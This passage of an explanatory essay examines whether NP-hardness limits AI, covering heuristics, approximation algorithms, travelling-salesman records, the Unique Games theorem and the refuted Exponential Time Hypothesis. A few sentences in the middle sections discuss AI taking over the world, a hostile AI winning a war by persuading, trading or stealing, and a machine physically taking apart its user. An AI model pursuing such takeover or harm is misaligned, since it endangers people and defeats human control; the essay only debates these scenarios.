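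Specialised methods exploit what an agent already knows about its inputs. A method that sorts a billion items by comparing them with one another needs about 30 billion comparisons. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can read the list once, keep a tally for each mark and write the marks out in order, which takes about two billion steps. The same idea helps with much harder problems. Van Rooij (2026), in *Computational complexity for hype immunity*, explains a lenient definition of tractability that covers problems solvable in

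f(k) × n^α steps

where n is the size of the input, α is a constant, and k measures some feature of the input that is usually much smaller than n. The function f may grow exponentially. If f(k) is 2^k, α is 1 and k is 10, an input of a million items takes about a billion steps, or one second on the computer in the delivery example. Van Rooij, one of the people behind the Ingenia theorem, wrote the post to protect readers from hype about AI, but the definition is useful to Gwern as well. It describes exactly when a hard problem becomes easy. Whoever relies on it has to show that k really is small in the tasks that matter.

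Accepting a nearly perfect answer often saves the most computation. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses chess as its example. Provably perfect play requires searching more positions than any computer could examine, so even a superintelligence won't achieve it. Very strong play takes far less computation. Gwern uses the same fact to argue against Myhrvold, who named chess and Go as games that machines had mastered. On boards of unlimited size, Go is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so by Myhrvold's reasoning machines should not have been able to master it.

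Finally, an agent can change the problem. A self-driving car that sees less well than a person can carry laser sensors. A warehouse robot that steers badly can follow barcodes that its owners stick to the floor. Gwern's best example is code-breaking, where the difficulty of the underlying mathematics was often one of the least important things protecting a message. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the US National Security Agency got around strong encryption by intercepting computers in the post and planting hardware in them, tapping private cables between data centres, and obtaining keys through legal orders.

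Gwern also mentions that some hardness conjectures may be false. The results of autumn 2026 offer little support for this. The Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP were both proved. Aaronson says computer scientists had considered the second a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The Exponential Time Hypothesis did turn out to be false, but this has had no practical benefit so far. Recht (2026) reports in *Galactus the Devourer* that OpenAI's new method for satisfiability falls back on exhaustive search unless the problem has vastly more variables than there are atoms in the universe.

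### Better heuristics than ours

If P ≠ NP, brains probably face the same limit as computers. Aaronson concludes that this limit would not stop robots from taking over the world, because they wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly. They would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" over a billion years of evolution.

On this view, how far a machine falls short of perfection matters less than how far people fall short of the best a machine can feasibly compute. Researchers have measured part of that second gap in chess and Go. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, was surprised at how far top grandmasters are from perfection. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen reports that, except at their very best, they are lucky to choose Rybka's preferred move 55% of the time. A 2021 analysis that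 Gwern also cites found that professional Go players lose about 1.2% of their chance of winning with every move. So people who had trained since childhood played well below what was possible. Unlike medicine and politics, however, these games have simple, complete rules, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself.

Aaronson did not conclude that good heuristics are always available. Cryptography is built on problems for which nobody has any. He also suspects that our experience misleads us, because we never attempt the searches that look hopeless. One of his examples was searching all possible proofs of up to a billion lines for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an old conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 Aaronson reported that Anthropic had proved a generalised version of the hypothesis. Nobody had to search through every possible proof, so better heuristics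 solved at least one problem that looked hopeless by brute force. Nobody knows how many other such problems they would solve.

Gwern's objection to the third premise is about constant factors. Two agents' running times can grow at the same rate with problem size while one agent runs thousands of times faster, thanks to better code or specialised chips. Gwern argues that the faster agent could then handle problems several times as large. This is true of methods that take n² steps, but extra speed barely increases the size of problem that a 2ⁿ-step method can handle, so the pessimists are right about exact methods like Held and Karp's. A faster machine can solve much larger problems only if a method whose running time grows more slowly, exact or approximate, is good enough.

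### How a small advantage grows

The fourth and fifth premises are about what a better answer is worth. Gwern argues that in competition a slight lead can decide the outcome. An athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second. A delivery company that earns $3 on every $100 of sales and cuts its $97 of costs by 1% raises its profit by almost a third, at least until its rivals do the same. Advantages also build up over time. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has 61% more money after 50 years.

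Gwern works through an example from chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and in 2016 the best program, Komodo, had a rating of about 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo's expected score per game as

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.19)) = 0.94

Suppose that Komodo wins each game with probability 0.94 and otherwise loses. It loses a five-game match if it loses three, four or five games, and the probability of that is

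10 × 0.06³ × 0.94² + 5 × 0.06⁴ × 0.94 + 0.06⁵ = 0.002

So it wins 99.8% of matches and loses about one in 500.

The calculation ignores draws, which count as half a point in an expected score. A score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88% of games, draws 12% and never loses. In that case it fails to win a match only when all five games are draws, about once in 40,000 matches. Ignoring draws may therefore overstate Carlsen's chances. The ratings are also only roughly comparable, because people earn theirs mostly against other people and programs against other programs.

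The result depends more on the assumption that the games are independent. If Carlsen found a weakness in the program, he could use it again in the next game. Something like this happened in Go in 2023, when the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading program in 14 games out of 15 by repeating a trick that another program had discovered. If the winner of the first game always won the other four, Komodo would win 94% of matches, and playing five games instead of one wouldn't increase its advantage at all.

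Komodo's advantage is also large to begin with, since a score of 0.94 means odds of about 15 to 1. The table shows what happens to smaller advantages, again assuming no draws and independent games.

| Chance of winning one game | Wins most of 5 games | Wins most of 101 games | Wins all 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 3% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% | 8% |
| 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% | 73% |

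A player with a 51% chance of winning each game would need a match of roughly 20,000 games to be as likely to win the match as Komodo is in five. Small advantages become decisive only for an agent that gets many separate chances to use them. Unlike a general planning an invasion, a stock trader may get that many in a day.

Gwern's other example is the brain. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human has 86 billion, 113 times as many. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, yet humans went to the moon and drove many species to extinction. This is good evidence that gains can diminish and still have enormous consequences, but weaker evidence about how much extra computation helps, since humans also have hands, language and the accumulated knowledge of earlier generations. Elephants have more neurons than humans, 267 billion, which Gwern attributes largely to their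 body size.

The seventh premise, that many AIs together make little difference if each one alone makes little difference, doesn't account for how easily software can be copied. Producing a human Go champion takes a pool of millions of children and 15 years or more of training, whereas anyone with the program can copy AlphaZero onto another computer. If millions of copies do ordinary work, their combined effect could be huge even if none of them is better than a person. Copying helps less with problems that are hard to divide. A million copies sharing an exhaustive search that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only 20 more items than one copy can in the same time. Genewein and colleagues leave open which kinds of task a large group of AIs could do much better than its members.

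### Where rewards flatten and mistakes are fatal

Some tasks have a ceiling on performance. In noughts and crosses, a child who knows the right replies can draw against any machine. Chess probably has a ceiling too. A commenter on *Why I'm sceptical of foom* argues that perfect players would always draw with one another, so no engine could reach a rating of one million. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, asks whether the world in general has such limits. People can mostly follow what a superhuman chess program is doing because it is still playing chess, but a superintelligence in a domain without such bounds might become impossible to understand.

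Resources can also outweigh skill. Another commenter on the first of those posts asked whether any chess program could beat an average player who starts with an extra queen. Programs trained for handicap games have since beaten many ordinary players at that handicap in fast games, so skill was worth more than the question implied. But skill still has a limit, because a player with only a king can't give checkmate. A commenter in *Does this imply convergence for rampant AGI systems?* similarly argues that a hostile AI can't win a war, however clever it is, if the defenders have enough robots and weapons. That is surely true if the imbalance is large enough, but an AI that can persuade, trade or steal may not stay outnumbered.

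The last column of the table shows another kind of limit, since Komodo would win all five games only 73% of the time. If a plan has 100 steps and any mistake is fatal, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed 37% of the time, and an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed 90% of the time. Long chains of steps make every agent less reliable, but they also widen the gap between a careful agent and a slightly less careful one. Much depends on whether an agent can check its work and try again. Some commenters on *10 quick takes about AGI* doubted that any intelligence could carry out a complicated plan on its first attempt. Others replied that a machine could often experiment, and would need far fewer attempts than people do.

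### How much the objections prove

Gwern writes that any one of these objections, if true, "destroys the argument". That is correct for the eight-step argument, which fails if any step does. But most of the objections show only that NP-hardness doesn't settle how capable AI will be. One of these is that typical inputs differ from the worst ones. Even if an agent's problems are typical, they might still be hard. A problem with no fast exact method might also have no good approximation.

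Other points give positive reasons to expect a lot from AI, none of which depends on complexity theory. In chess and Go, machines turned out to be capable of playing far better than the best humans. Software is easy to copy, and a modest advantage becomes decisive when an agent gets many separate chances. The strength of these reasons varies from task to task.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Its author admits in the comments that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some ciphers, but doubts that this matters to a machine that could physically take apart both a computer and its user. The author also notes that engineers design processors and engines without trying every possible arrangement of parts. Someone who had never seen a modern processor might well have guessed that designing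 one was intractable.

Some informed readers on LessWrong, where people have debated Gwern's essay, think that this goes too far. They accept that worst-case results for exact answers are weak evidence about AI, but they consider complexity a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures the steps needed for an approximate answer in the average case. For example, sorting n items takes about n log n steps and is easy in practice, while simulating quantum systems appears to take exponentially many steps and is hard. One reader had claimed that a problem's complexity class is approximately zero evidence of anything practical, but withdrew the strong version of the claim after this discussion. Knowing a problem's complexity can also help researchers avoid methods that won't work, such as applying exact probability theory to a large network of uncertain facts.

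Theorems about heuristics themselves give this view better support.

*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) reviews results that limit how often a fast heuristic can be right on an NP-hard problem. For example, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can keep its number of mistakes at each input size below a fixed power of that size. This rules out a level of accuracy that most users don't need. It doesn't rule out a method that is wrong on one input in a trillion, because the number of mistakes such a method makes grows exponentially with input size.

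In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepted that much of AI consists of heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he argued that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem well, "even approximately". Roman Yampolskiy goes further in a passage quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), arguing that if P ≠ NP, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and any improvement in those will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The claim about hardware doesn't follow, because P ≠ NP would rule out fast exact methods but wouldn't show that anyone has already found the best approximate ones.

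Genewein and colleagues say that a useful negative result would identify problems that are hard to solve exactly and also have no good approximations. They say that theorists know much less about approximations than about exact solutions, and that for many problems, running an approximation may be the only way to find out how good it is. Theorists have some results of this kind, including those that follow from the Unique Games Conjecture, but these too are about the worst case. To limit AI in practice, a theorem would have to cover the inputs that an AI actually encounters.

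Both sides can agree that neither people nor machines can solve the worst cases exactly. They disagree about how much accuracy a fast method has to lose, and about whether real problems are more like Rintanen's satellites or more like ciphers. They also disagree about how far human experts are, outside games, from the best heuristics that are practical to run, and about how much a slightly better answer is worth. Gwern says that anyone deriving limits on AI from its computing resources must show how the efficiency of algorithms affects performance on real tasks, and how that performance affects economic or military results. Anyone who predicts enormous capabilities has to do the same.

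## How much accuracy approximation algorithms keep, and where they fail

NP-hard problems differ widely in how much accuracy a fast method has to give up. For some, a fast method can get as close to the best answer as anyone likes, while for others, guaranteeing even a remotely good answer is as hard as finding the best one.

Computer scientists compare methods by their approximation ratio, the worst-case ratio between the value a method finds and the best possible value. In route planning, a ratio of 2 means the route is never more than twice as long as the shortest. When the goal is the largest value, the ratio is below 1, so 0.9 means the method always finds at least 90% of the best value.

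### Routes with a guarantee

The nearest-address rule from the delivery example has no fixed ratio. On the worst maps, its route exceeds the shortest by a factor that keeps growing with the number of stops, roughly as log n. Another simple method, tree doubling, never exceeds a factor of two:

1. Find the shortest set of roads that connects all the stops, which computer scientists call a minimum spanning tree. To do this, go through the roads from shortest to longest and keep each one that joins two groups of stops with no connection yet.
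2. Drive all the way round the tree and back to the start, which uses each road once in each direction.
3. Whenever the drive would return to an earlier stop, go straight to the next new one instead.

The shortcuts in step 3 add no distance as long as a direct trip is never longer than a trip through another stop, a condition called the triangle inequality. So the method's route is at most twice as long as the tree. The tree can't be longer than the shortest route, because removing one leg of that route leaves a set of roads that still connects every stop. If the shortest route is 100 km, the tree is at most 100 km and the method's route is at most 200 km.

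In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a way to turn the tree into a route that adds less length than doubling every road. A van can drive every road of a connected network exactly once and finish where it started if an even number of roads meet at each stop. Tree doubling makes these numbers even by using every road twice, but only the stops with an odd number of roads need an extra one. The number of such stops is always even, so Christofides and Serdyukov paired them up in the way that gave the smallest total length and added a road between each pair.

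The extra roads add at most half the length of the shortest route. Skipping every stop on that route except the odd ones leaves a loop no longer than the route itself. Alternate legs of this loop pair up the odd stops in one way, and the remaining legs pair them up in another. The shorter pairing is at most half the length of the loop. The tree and the extra roads together are therefore at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest route.

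Nobody improved on 3/2 for general distances until 2020, when Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan proved a ratio of 3/2 minus 10⁻³⁶. Their algorithm picks the tree at random, from a distribution chosen so that pairing the odd stops adds slightly less distance on average. Later work raised the margin to 2.18 × 10⁻³⁴, and *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026) raised it to about 2.06 × 10⁻³⁰. On a route of 7.5 million kilometres, that margin is about a hundred-thousandth of the width of a proton. All three results are for the same algorithm, and only the analysis improved, so the algorithm may be much better than anyone has proved.

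In the metric travelling salesman problem, guaranteeing a route within about 0.8% of the shortest (a factor of 123/122) is NP-hard. The smallest error that a fast algorithm can guarantee could be anywhere between 0.8% and 50%. An old conjecture, described in *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant*, would, if true, give a fast way to estimate the length of the shortest route to within a factor of 4/3.

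The guarantee also depends on the kind of distance. For straight-line distances on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time methods can keep the error within any chosen limit above zero, although the running time grows steeply as that limit shrinks. When one-way streets make a trip longer in one direction than in the other, the best guarantee so far is a route at most just under 15 times as long as the shortest.

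Without the triangle inequality, no polynomial-time algorithm for the travelling salesman problem can guarantee a fixed approximation ratio unless P = NP. The proof uses another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a network of n towns has a loop that visits each town once. The distance between two towns is 1 if a road joins them and a million times n if not. If such a loop exists, the shortest route through all the towns has length n. Otherwise, every route is longer than a million times n. A polynomial-time algorithm that always came within a factor of a million of the shortest route would therefore determine whether the loop exists.

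### What heuristics achieve on real maps

In practice, heuristics do far better than these guarantees suggest. In the 1990s David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch tested several on points scattered at random. The nearest-address rule gave routes about 25% longer than the shortest, Christofides's method about 10%, and the Lin–Kernighan heuristic about 2%. Lin–Kernighan starts with a complete route, then repeatedly removes a few legs and reconnects the pieces to shorten the route. It has no guarantee comparable to Christofides's.

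To measure such errors without knowing the shortest route, researchers calculate a lower bound on its length. A real route either uses a leg or doesn't, but they allow fractions of legs, which makes the calculation much easier. Every real route is still allowed, so the result can't be longer than the shortest one. They then raise the bound by adding rules that all real routes obey.

The most famous large test is the tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, Yuichi Nagata found the best route so far in October 2025, beating the previous record by 44 metres. His route is 7,515,756 km long and the lower bound is 7,512,218 km, so it is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible route. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives 0.0474% and dates it to 2007, but that figure combines the lower bound from June 2007 with a route that Keld Helsgaun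 found in October 2011. Nagata's route, found 14 years later, is only 22 km shorter than Helsgaun's.

The lower bound has not changed since 2007, so much of the remaining gap may come from a weak bound. A better bound has narrowed the gap before. An earlier page of the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* described Helsgaun's route of December 2003 as at most 0.076% longer than the shortest. Measured against the 2007 bound, the same route is at most 0.055% longer.

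Proving that a route is the shortest usually takes far more computation than finding a very good one. In 2006 William Cook and colleagues solved an 85,900-stop problem from the design of a computer chip exactly, using about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines. Some smaller problems are still unsolved, including one from 2002 with 17,845 stops. That year, ten runs of a heuristic, taking 61 hours on one processor, produced a route of length 48,100. The University of Waterloo's *PJH17845* page lists the problem as open, with a best route of 48,092 and a lower bound of 48,083, so the heuristic's route was at most about 0.035% longer than the shortest.

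The table adds several national maps, using route lengths and bounds from the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances*, last updated in July 2022.

| Map | Stops | Excess over the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chip (2002) | 17,845 | at most 0.019% |
| Sweden | 24,978 | none (exact) |
| Burma | 33,708 | at most 0.029% |
| China | 71,009 | at most 0.023% |
| Computer chip (solved 2006) | 85,900 | none (exact) |
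| World | 1,904,711 | at most 0.0471% |

Exact methods have not solved much larger problems since the chip problem in 2006. In 2025, Cook and colleagues found the shortest walking route through 81,998 bars in South Korea, slightly fewer stops than the chip problem had.

These results are strong evidence for Gwern's claim that an agent can do well without exact answers. However, the travelling salesman problem is a favourable example because researchers have worked on it for decades, distances on a real map have a lot of structure, and it is easy to check which of two routes is shorter.

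### Choosing how much accuracy to buy

For some NP-hard problems, the user can choose the error in advance, and making it smaller takes a moderate amount of extra computation. One example is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable load that stays within a weight limit. Suppose a courier can carry 10 kg and has four items to choose from.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value in units of £25, rounded down |
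|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | £1,000 | 40 |
| B | 3 kg | £524 | 20 |
| C | 3 kg | £499 | 19 |
| D | 4 kg | £600 | 24 |

An exact method keeps a list of every possible total value, from £1 to £2,623, with the lightest load that achieves each total. It considers the items one at a time and checks, for each total, whether adding the new item to an earlier load reaches that total with less weight. It then picks the highest total whose load weighs no more than 10 kg. This works well when the values are small whole numbers, but the list becomes very long when they are large or precise. Valuing the same items to the penny would make it 100 times as long.

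The approximate method rounds the values first. With n items, a highest value of v and a permitted error of ε, it measures value in units of

K = ε × v / n

and drops any fraction of a unit. For an error of 10%, K is 0.1 × £1,000 / 4, or £25, and the list shrinks from 2,623 totals to 103.

The rounded values of A and D add up to 64, while those of B, C and D add up to 63, so the method chooses A and D, which are worth £1,600. The best load is B, C and D, worth £1,623, so the courier loses 1.4%. If the permitted error is 1%, K is £2.50, the list has 1,048 totals, and the method finds the best load.

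Rounding takes less than K off the value of each item, so it takes less than n × K, or ε × v, off the value of any load. If every item is light enough to carry on its own, the best load is worth at least v, so the loss is less than a fraction ε of the best value.

Each rounded value is at most n/ε, so the list has at most n²/ε totals. Going through the list once per item takes about n³/ε steps. For 100 items and an error of 1%, that is 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second on a computer that does a billion steps a second. Reducing the error to 0.1% increases the time to one second. Trying every possible load of the 100 items on the same computer would take 40 trillion years.

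Some NP-hard problems have a "fully polynomial-time approximation scheme", a method that gets within any chosen fraction ε of the best solution in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. The knapsack problem is one of them, so a company that needs to solve it has almost no reason to care that it is NP-hard.

### Goemans and Williamson's method

For many other problems, accuracy seems to stop at a fixed ratio to the best possible result. In Max-Cut, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Tossing a coin for each point puts the two ends of a link in different groups half the time, so on average it gets at least half of the best possible result. Nobody could guarantee much more until 1995, when Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method with a ratio of about 0.878.

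1. Label each point i with a number xᵢ, which is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. A link between points i and j then counts for (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2, which is 1 if they are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same group. Choosing the labels that maximise the total is NP-hard.
2. Replace each label with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction, in a space with as many dimensions as there are points. A link now counts for (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between its two arrows. Choosing the best arrows is a "semidefinite program", which computers can solve to any desired precision in polynomial time. Opposite arrows do the same job as +1 and −1, so the total is at least as large as the best cut.
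3. Divide the space in half at random, with a flat cut through the arrows' common starting point. The points whose arrows are on one side form the first group, and the others form the second.

The random cut separates two arrows at angle θ with probability θ/180°. For opposite arrows this probability is 1, the same as the link's count in step 2. It is lower than the count between 90° and 180°, and higher below 90°. The ratio of probability to count is lowest at about 133.6°, where the cut separates the arrows 74.2% of the time and the link counts for 0.845. That ratio is 0.742/0.845 = 0.878, so on average the method cuts at least 0.878 times the total from step 2, and therefore at least 0.878 times the best cut.

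If three points have a link between each pair, no division can cut more than two of the three links. The best arrows are 120° apart, so each link counts for 0.75 and the total is 2.25. The random cut separates each pair with probability 2/3, so it cuts two links on average, which is the best possible result. It falls short only of the 2.25 total, which no real division could reach.

### Proving that a better ratio is NP-hard

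To show that a good approximation is hard to find, theorists turn an NP-hard yes-or-no question into an optimisation problem whose best value is clearly higher when the answer is yes than when it is no. This gap would let a sufficiently accurate method tell the two cases apart, and so answer the original question.

Ni (2026) proved in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut...* that, for the version of Max-Cut with three groups, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some division cuts almost 29/30 of the links from networks in which no division cuts more than slightly over 9/10. Dividing 9/10 by 29/30 gives 27/29, or about 0.931, so it is NP-hard to guarantee a larger fraction of the maximum cut.

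In Max-3SAT, the input is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three different variables, and the aim is to make as many clauses true as possible. A clause is false for only one of the eight settings of its three variables, so setting every variable by coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for lists whose clauses can all be true at once. So if P ≠ NP, no fast method has a better worst-case ratio than coin-tossing.

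Håstad's limit still allows a guarantee of 87.5%, but some problems allow almost no guarantee. The maximum clique problem is to find the largest group of mutual friends in a network such as Facebook. Håstad and David Zuckerman showed that, in a network of n people, coming within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest group is NP-hard for any small constant ε > 0. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 250,000 for a million people, though the theorem is about growth, so this figure only illustrates the scale. Naming any single person already comes within a factor of n, so if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a much better result than that.

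Colouring is similar. Suppose a school knows that its exams can fit into three time slots without any student sitting two at once, but doesn't know how. In *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) proved that finding a timetable is NP-hard even if the school allows a thousand slots, or any other fixed number. Earlier proofs covered only up to five slots. The best fast methods need slightly fewer than n^0.2 slots for n exams, or about 16 for a million exams, ignoring constant factors. This is consistent with the proof because n^0.2 eventually exceeds any fixed number.

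### The Unique Games theorem

Theorists had long suspected that Goemans and Williamson's ratio was the best possible, but they could prove only that beating 16/17 (0.941) was NP-hard. In August 2026, *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* still listed closing this gap as an open problem. The best explanation for the gap was a conjecture Subhash Khot made in 2002.

A unique game is a list of constraints, each on two variables, in which the value of either variable determines the value of the other. For example, three variables might take the values 0 to 4, counting round in a circle so that 0 comes after 4, with the constraints

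x − y = 1, y − z = 1, z − x = 1

Adding the left-hand sides gives 0 and adding the right-hand sides gives 3, so no setting satisfies all three constraints, although many satisfy two.

Checking whether a unique game has a perfect solution is easy. An algorithm picks a value for one variable, and the constraints determine the values of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, the algorithm tries the next value for the first variable. This method fails if even a few constraints have to be violated, because relying on one of them can make every value derived from it wrong. Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values per variable, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints from games in which none satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture makes the same claim for percentages arbitrarily close to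 100 and 0.

An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and the company released the proof in October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the proof as a polynomial-time way to turn any 3SAT formula (a list of clauses like those in Max-3SAT) into a unique game. If the whole formula can be satisfied, some setting satisfies nearly all of the game's constraints. Otherwise, no setting satisfies more than a tiny fraction of them. The formal version covers the full statement in 475 files for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalled expecting in January that a proof was 10 to 20 years away. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that Fei, Minzer and Wang rushed to publish their own result after Minzer heard rumours of the proof on September 11.

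The theorem matters mainly because theorists had already spent more than 20 years working out its consequences. For Max-Cut, Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell had shown how to turn a unique game into a network where some division cuts about 84.5% of the links if the game is nearly satisfiable, but no division cuts more than about 74.2% if it is nearly unsatisfiable. Both percentages come from the worst angle in Goemans and Williamson's method, and their ratio is again 0.878. Beating 0.878 by any fixed amount is therefore NP-hard.

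In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra extended this to every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible and each constraint involves only a few variables. For each of these problems, a suitable semidefinite program gives the best ratio that any polynomial-time method can guarantee, unless P = NP. These results all depended on the conjecture and are now established. OpenAI's model also proved the main ones without using unique games, according to messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz that Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*.

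The table shows how much the theorem changed for three problems. In the third, vertex cover, the goal is to choose the smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every link. A simple method repeatedly picks a link with neither end in the set and adds both ends. Any solution must include at least one end of each picked link, so the result is at most twice the smallest possible size.

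| Problem | Best guarantee | Beating this was NP-hard without the theorem | Beating this is NP-hard with the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut, two groups | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.878 |
| Max-Cut, three groups | 0.836 | 0.931 | 0.836 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | 1.414 | 2 |

Max-SAT allows clauses of any length, and setting the variables by coin toss satisfies, on average, only half of the clauses that have a single variable. In *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*, Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed that, under those two assumptions, no fast method can guarantee 7/8, which theorists had hoped a cleverer method could do. Under the same assumptions, no fast method can guarantee 0.8742 even when clauses have at most five variables. They obtained the result using ChatGPT 6 Astra.

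Walsh's claim about the limits of heuristics now has better support, at least for the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast program, whether a person or an AI designs it, can guarantee a cut larger than 0.878 times the maximum on Max-Cut. How much this matters in practice depends on the problem. A perfect method for Max-Cut would improve on Goemans and Williamson's by less than 14%, and usually by much less, while a perfect method for maximum clique could in principle find a group thousands of times larger than an approximation algorithm finds.

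Outside the problems that Raghavendra's result covers, a poor guarantee may only mean that nobody has found a better method yet. OpenAI's October release contained new approximation methods as well as limits. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists one that finds a string containing every fragment in a given collection, at most twice as long as the shortest possible one. Aaronson mentions a fast randomised method for estimating the number of ways to divide all the points of a network into linked pairs.

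### Reasoning under uncertainty

An intelligent agent constantly has to work out how likely something is, given what it has observed. Computer scientists often represent such problems as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts such as diseases, symptoms and test results. Each fact has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the facts that directly influence it. Inference means calculating the probability of one fact, such as a disease, given observations of others.

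Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even a rough estimate is NP-hard. Someone who answers "50%" to every question is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points, and Dagum and Luby showed that guaranteeing any smaller maximum error is NP-hard.

If a fast program could always estimate probabilities to within 49 percentage points, we could use it to solve the satisfiability problem. We would build a network in which each variable of a formula is a coin toss and a final fact, F, is true exactly when the whole formula is true. We would then have the program estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that F is true.

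- If the answer is above 50%, the real probability is above 1%, so at least one solution has the first variable true.
- If the answer is 50% or less, the real probability is at most 99%, so at least one solution has it false.

The algorithm sets the first variable according to the answer, then repeats this for each remaining variable. After one question per variable, the answers give a complete solution. If the formula has no solution, the answers will be meaningless, but a quick check will reveal this.

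The observation makes the problem difficult. Without one, a computer can simulate the network repeatedly and count how often the fact is true. About 18,000 simulations give an estimate within one percentage point 95% of the time, however large the network is. With an observation, this simple method can use only the simulations that match it. If one in a million matches, getting 18,000 usable simulations requires running about 18 billion.

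These results matter to cognitive scientists who model human thought as Bayesian inference. Critics object that such inference is intractable, and some modellers reply that brains approximate it. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij answered these modellers in "Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure" (2011), citing proofs that the computations in existing models are intractable even to approximate. They argued that proposing an approximate method, such as random sampling, doesn't answer the objection, because the method may also need exponential time. They didn't deny that brains may use such methods.

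Likewise, anyone who predicts that an AI will get around a hard problem by approximating should explain what makes the approximation feasible. People reason under uncertainty with some success, so either the problems they face are easier than the general case or they manage without any guarantee of accuracy. Both could be true of machines too.

Inference is feasible on some networks, such as those with few loops. Treewidth measures how tangled a network's connections are, starting at 1 for a tree, which has no loops. If each fact is either true or false, exact inference on n facts with treewidth k takes roughly n × 2^(k+1) steps. This fits the lenient definition of tractability that van Rooij explained, with treewidth as the feature that has to be small. For 100 facts and a treewidth of 10, inference takes about 200,000 steps, or a fraction of a millisecond at a billion steps a second. At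 the same speed, it would take two and a half days with a treewidth of 40 and more than 7,000 years with a treewidth of 60.

In 2010 Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued that small treewidth is also necessary for any method that has to work for all probability tables. Their proof relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models have since refuted this hypothesis, so the question is open again.

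Approximate inference can also be feasible when treewidth is large. In 1997 Dagum and Luby published a randomised method that is provably fast when there are only a few observations and none of the network's probabilities is very close to zero. No observation can then be astronomically unlikely, so the computer doesn't waste nearly all of its simulations. The network in the hardness proof does have probabilities of zero, because logic determines F from the coin tosses and the tables that connect them contain only zeros and ones.

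## Whether worst-case theorems predict what computers can do

That treewidth result depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a good test of how much worst-case conjectures matter in practice. Computer scientists built on the hypothesis for 27 years, until AI proved it false in October 2026. If such conjectures determined what computers can do, programs for many hard problems should now be much faster.

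### A false hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have at most three variables each. Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, but *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ, or 2^(0.694n). According to the hypothesis, researchers could keep lowering the exponent, but there is some constant c greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

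A stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, covers clauses of up to k variables. It holds that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no method can finish in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If so, any method's possible savings over trying every setting shrink as the clauses get longer.

Models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted both versions. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's method on 16 October without human input, according to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's method works for any fixed k. Fortnow gave its running time on Computational Complexity as

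(n + m)^O(1) × 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

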